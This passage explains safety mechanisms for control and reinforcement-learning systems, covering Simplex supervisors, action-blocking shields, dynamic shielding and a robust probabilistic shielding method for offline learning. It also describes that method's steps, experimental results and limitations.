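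*Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) notes that the original Simplex design protects against faults in the main controller, but not in the backup or the supervisor. The design would not protect against a camera fault that hides the car ahead from all three.

### Blocking unsafe actions

A *shield* checks individual actions for safety. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) describes two versions. One gives the learner a list of safe actions to choose from, and the other replaces the learner's chosen action only if it is unsafe. Both need a simplified model of the surroundings.

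*Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (2022) defines a state as safe if some strategy keeps the system safe whatever the surroundings do. This can include more states than a Simplex supervisor allows, because the strategy can differ from the backup controller's. If a car is too close to an obstacle to avoid it by braking, but the next lane is certain to stay empty, a shield can let the car continue, while a supervisor whose backup can only brake would already have intervened. Like Simplex, shielding rules out violations only in scenarios that start in a safe state, and some scenarios with preventable violations start in other states.

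Building a shield has become easier. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) automatically generates the model from a small grid world, which is much easier to model than a motorway, and calculates the shield once, before training. The calculation can allow for an adversary's worst possible behaviour, so the learner doesn't have to discover by trial and error how to escape.

Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026), in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, combine a shield with SPIBB. They object that SPIBB simply assumes the baseline is safe, and so sets no limit on the actual danger. Their method needs to know which states are unsafe and which transitions between states are possible, but it estimates the probabilities from recorded data:

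1. Estimate the probability of each transition, with a margin of error that shrinks as the data increase.
2. For each action, use the worst probabilities within those margins to calculate the chance of reaching a target without entering an unsafe state, assuming the safest choices afterwards.
3. Block the action if that chance is not above 1 − θ.
4. Remove the blocked actions from the baseline too, then run SPIBB with what remains.

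If every state has at least one action that passes, then with probability at least 1 − δ all the permitted actions meet the threshold. The experiments used δ = 10%, with each test repeated 1,000 times. In the largest experiment, a Pacman maze with 118,000 states, the worst 1% of the shielded policies did better than the average unshielded one, whatever the amount of data. On a frozen lake with holes, shielded policies trained on little data avoided the holes but never reached the goal.

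The threshold applies to each action separately and does not account for the risks already taken. Suppose θ is 1%, each of ten successive actions carries a risk of just under 1%, and the safest choices after each action would add no further risk. The shield permits all ten actions, although the total risk is nearly 10%. Galesloot and colleagues accept this to keep the calculation manageable. Their method also changes the baseline, so it guarantees improvement over the shielded baseline, not over the policy that produced the data.
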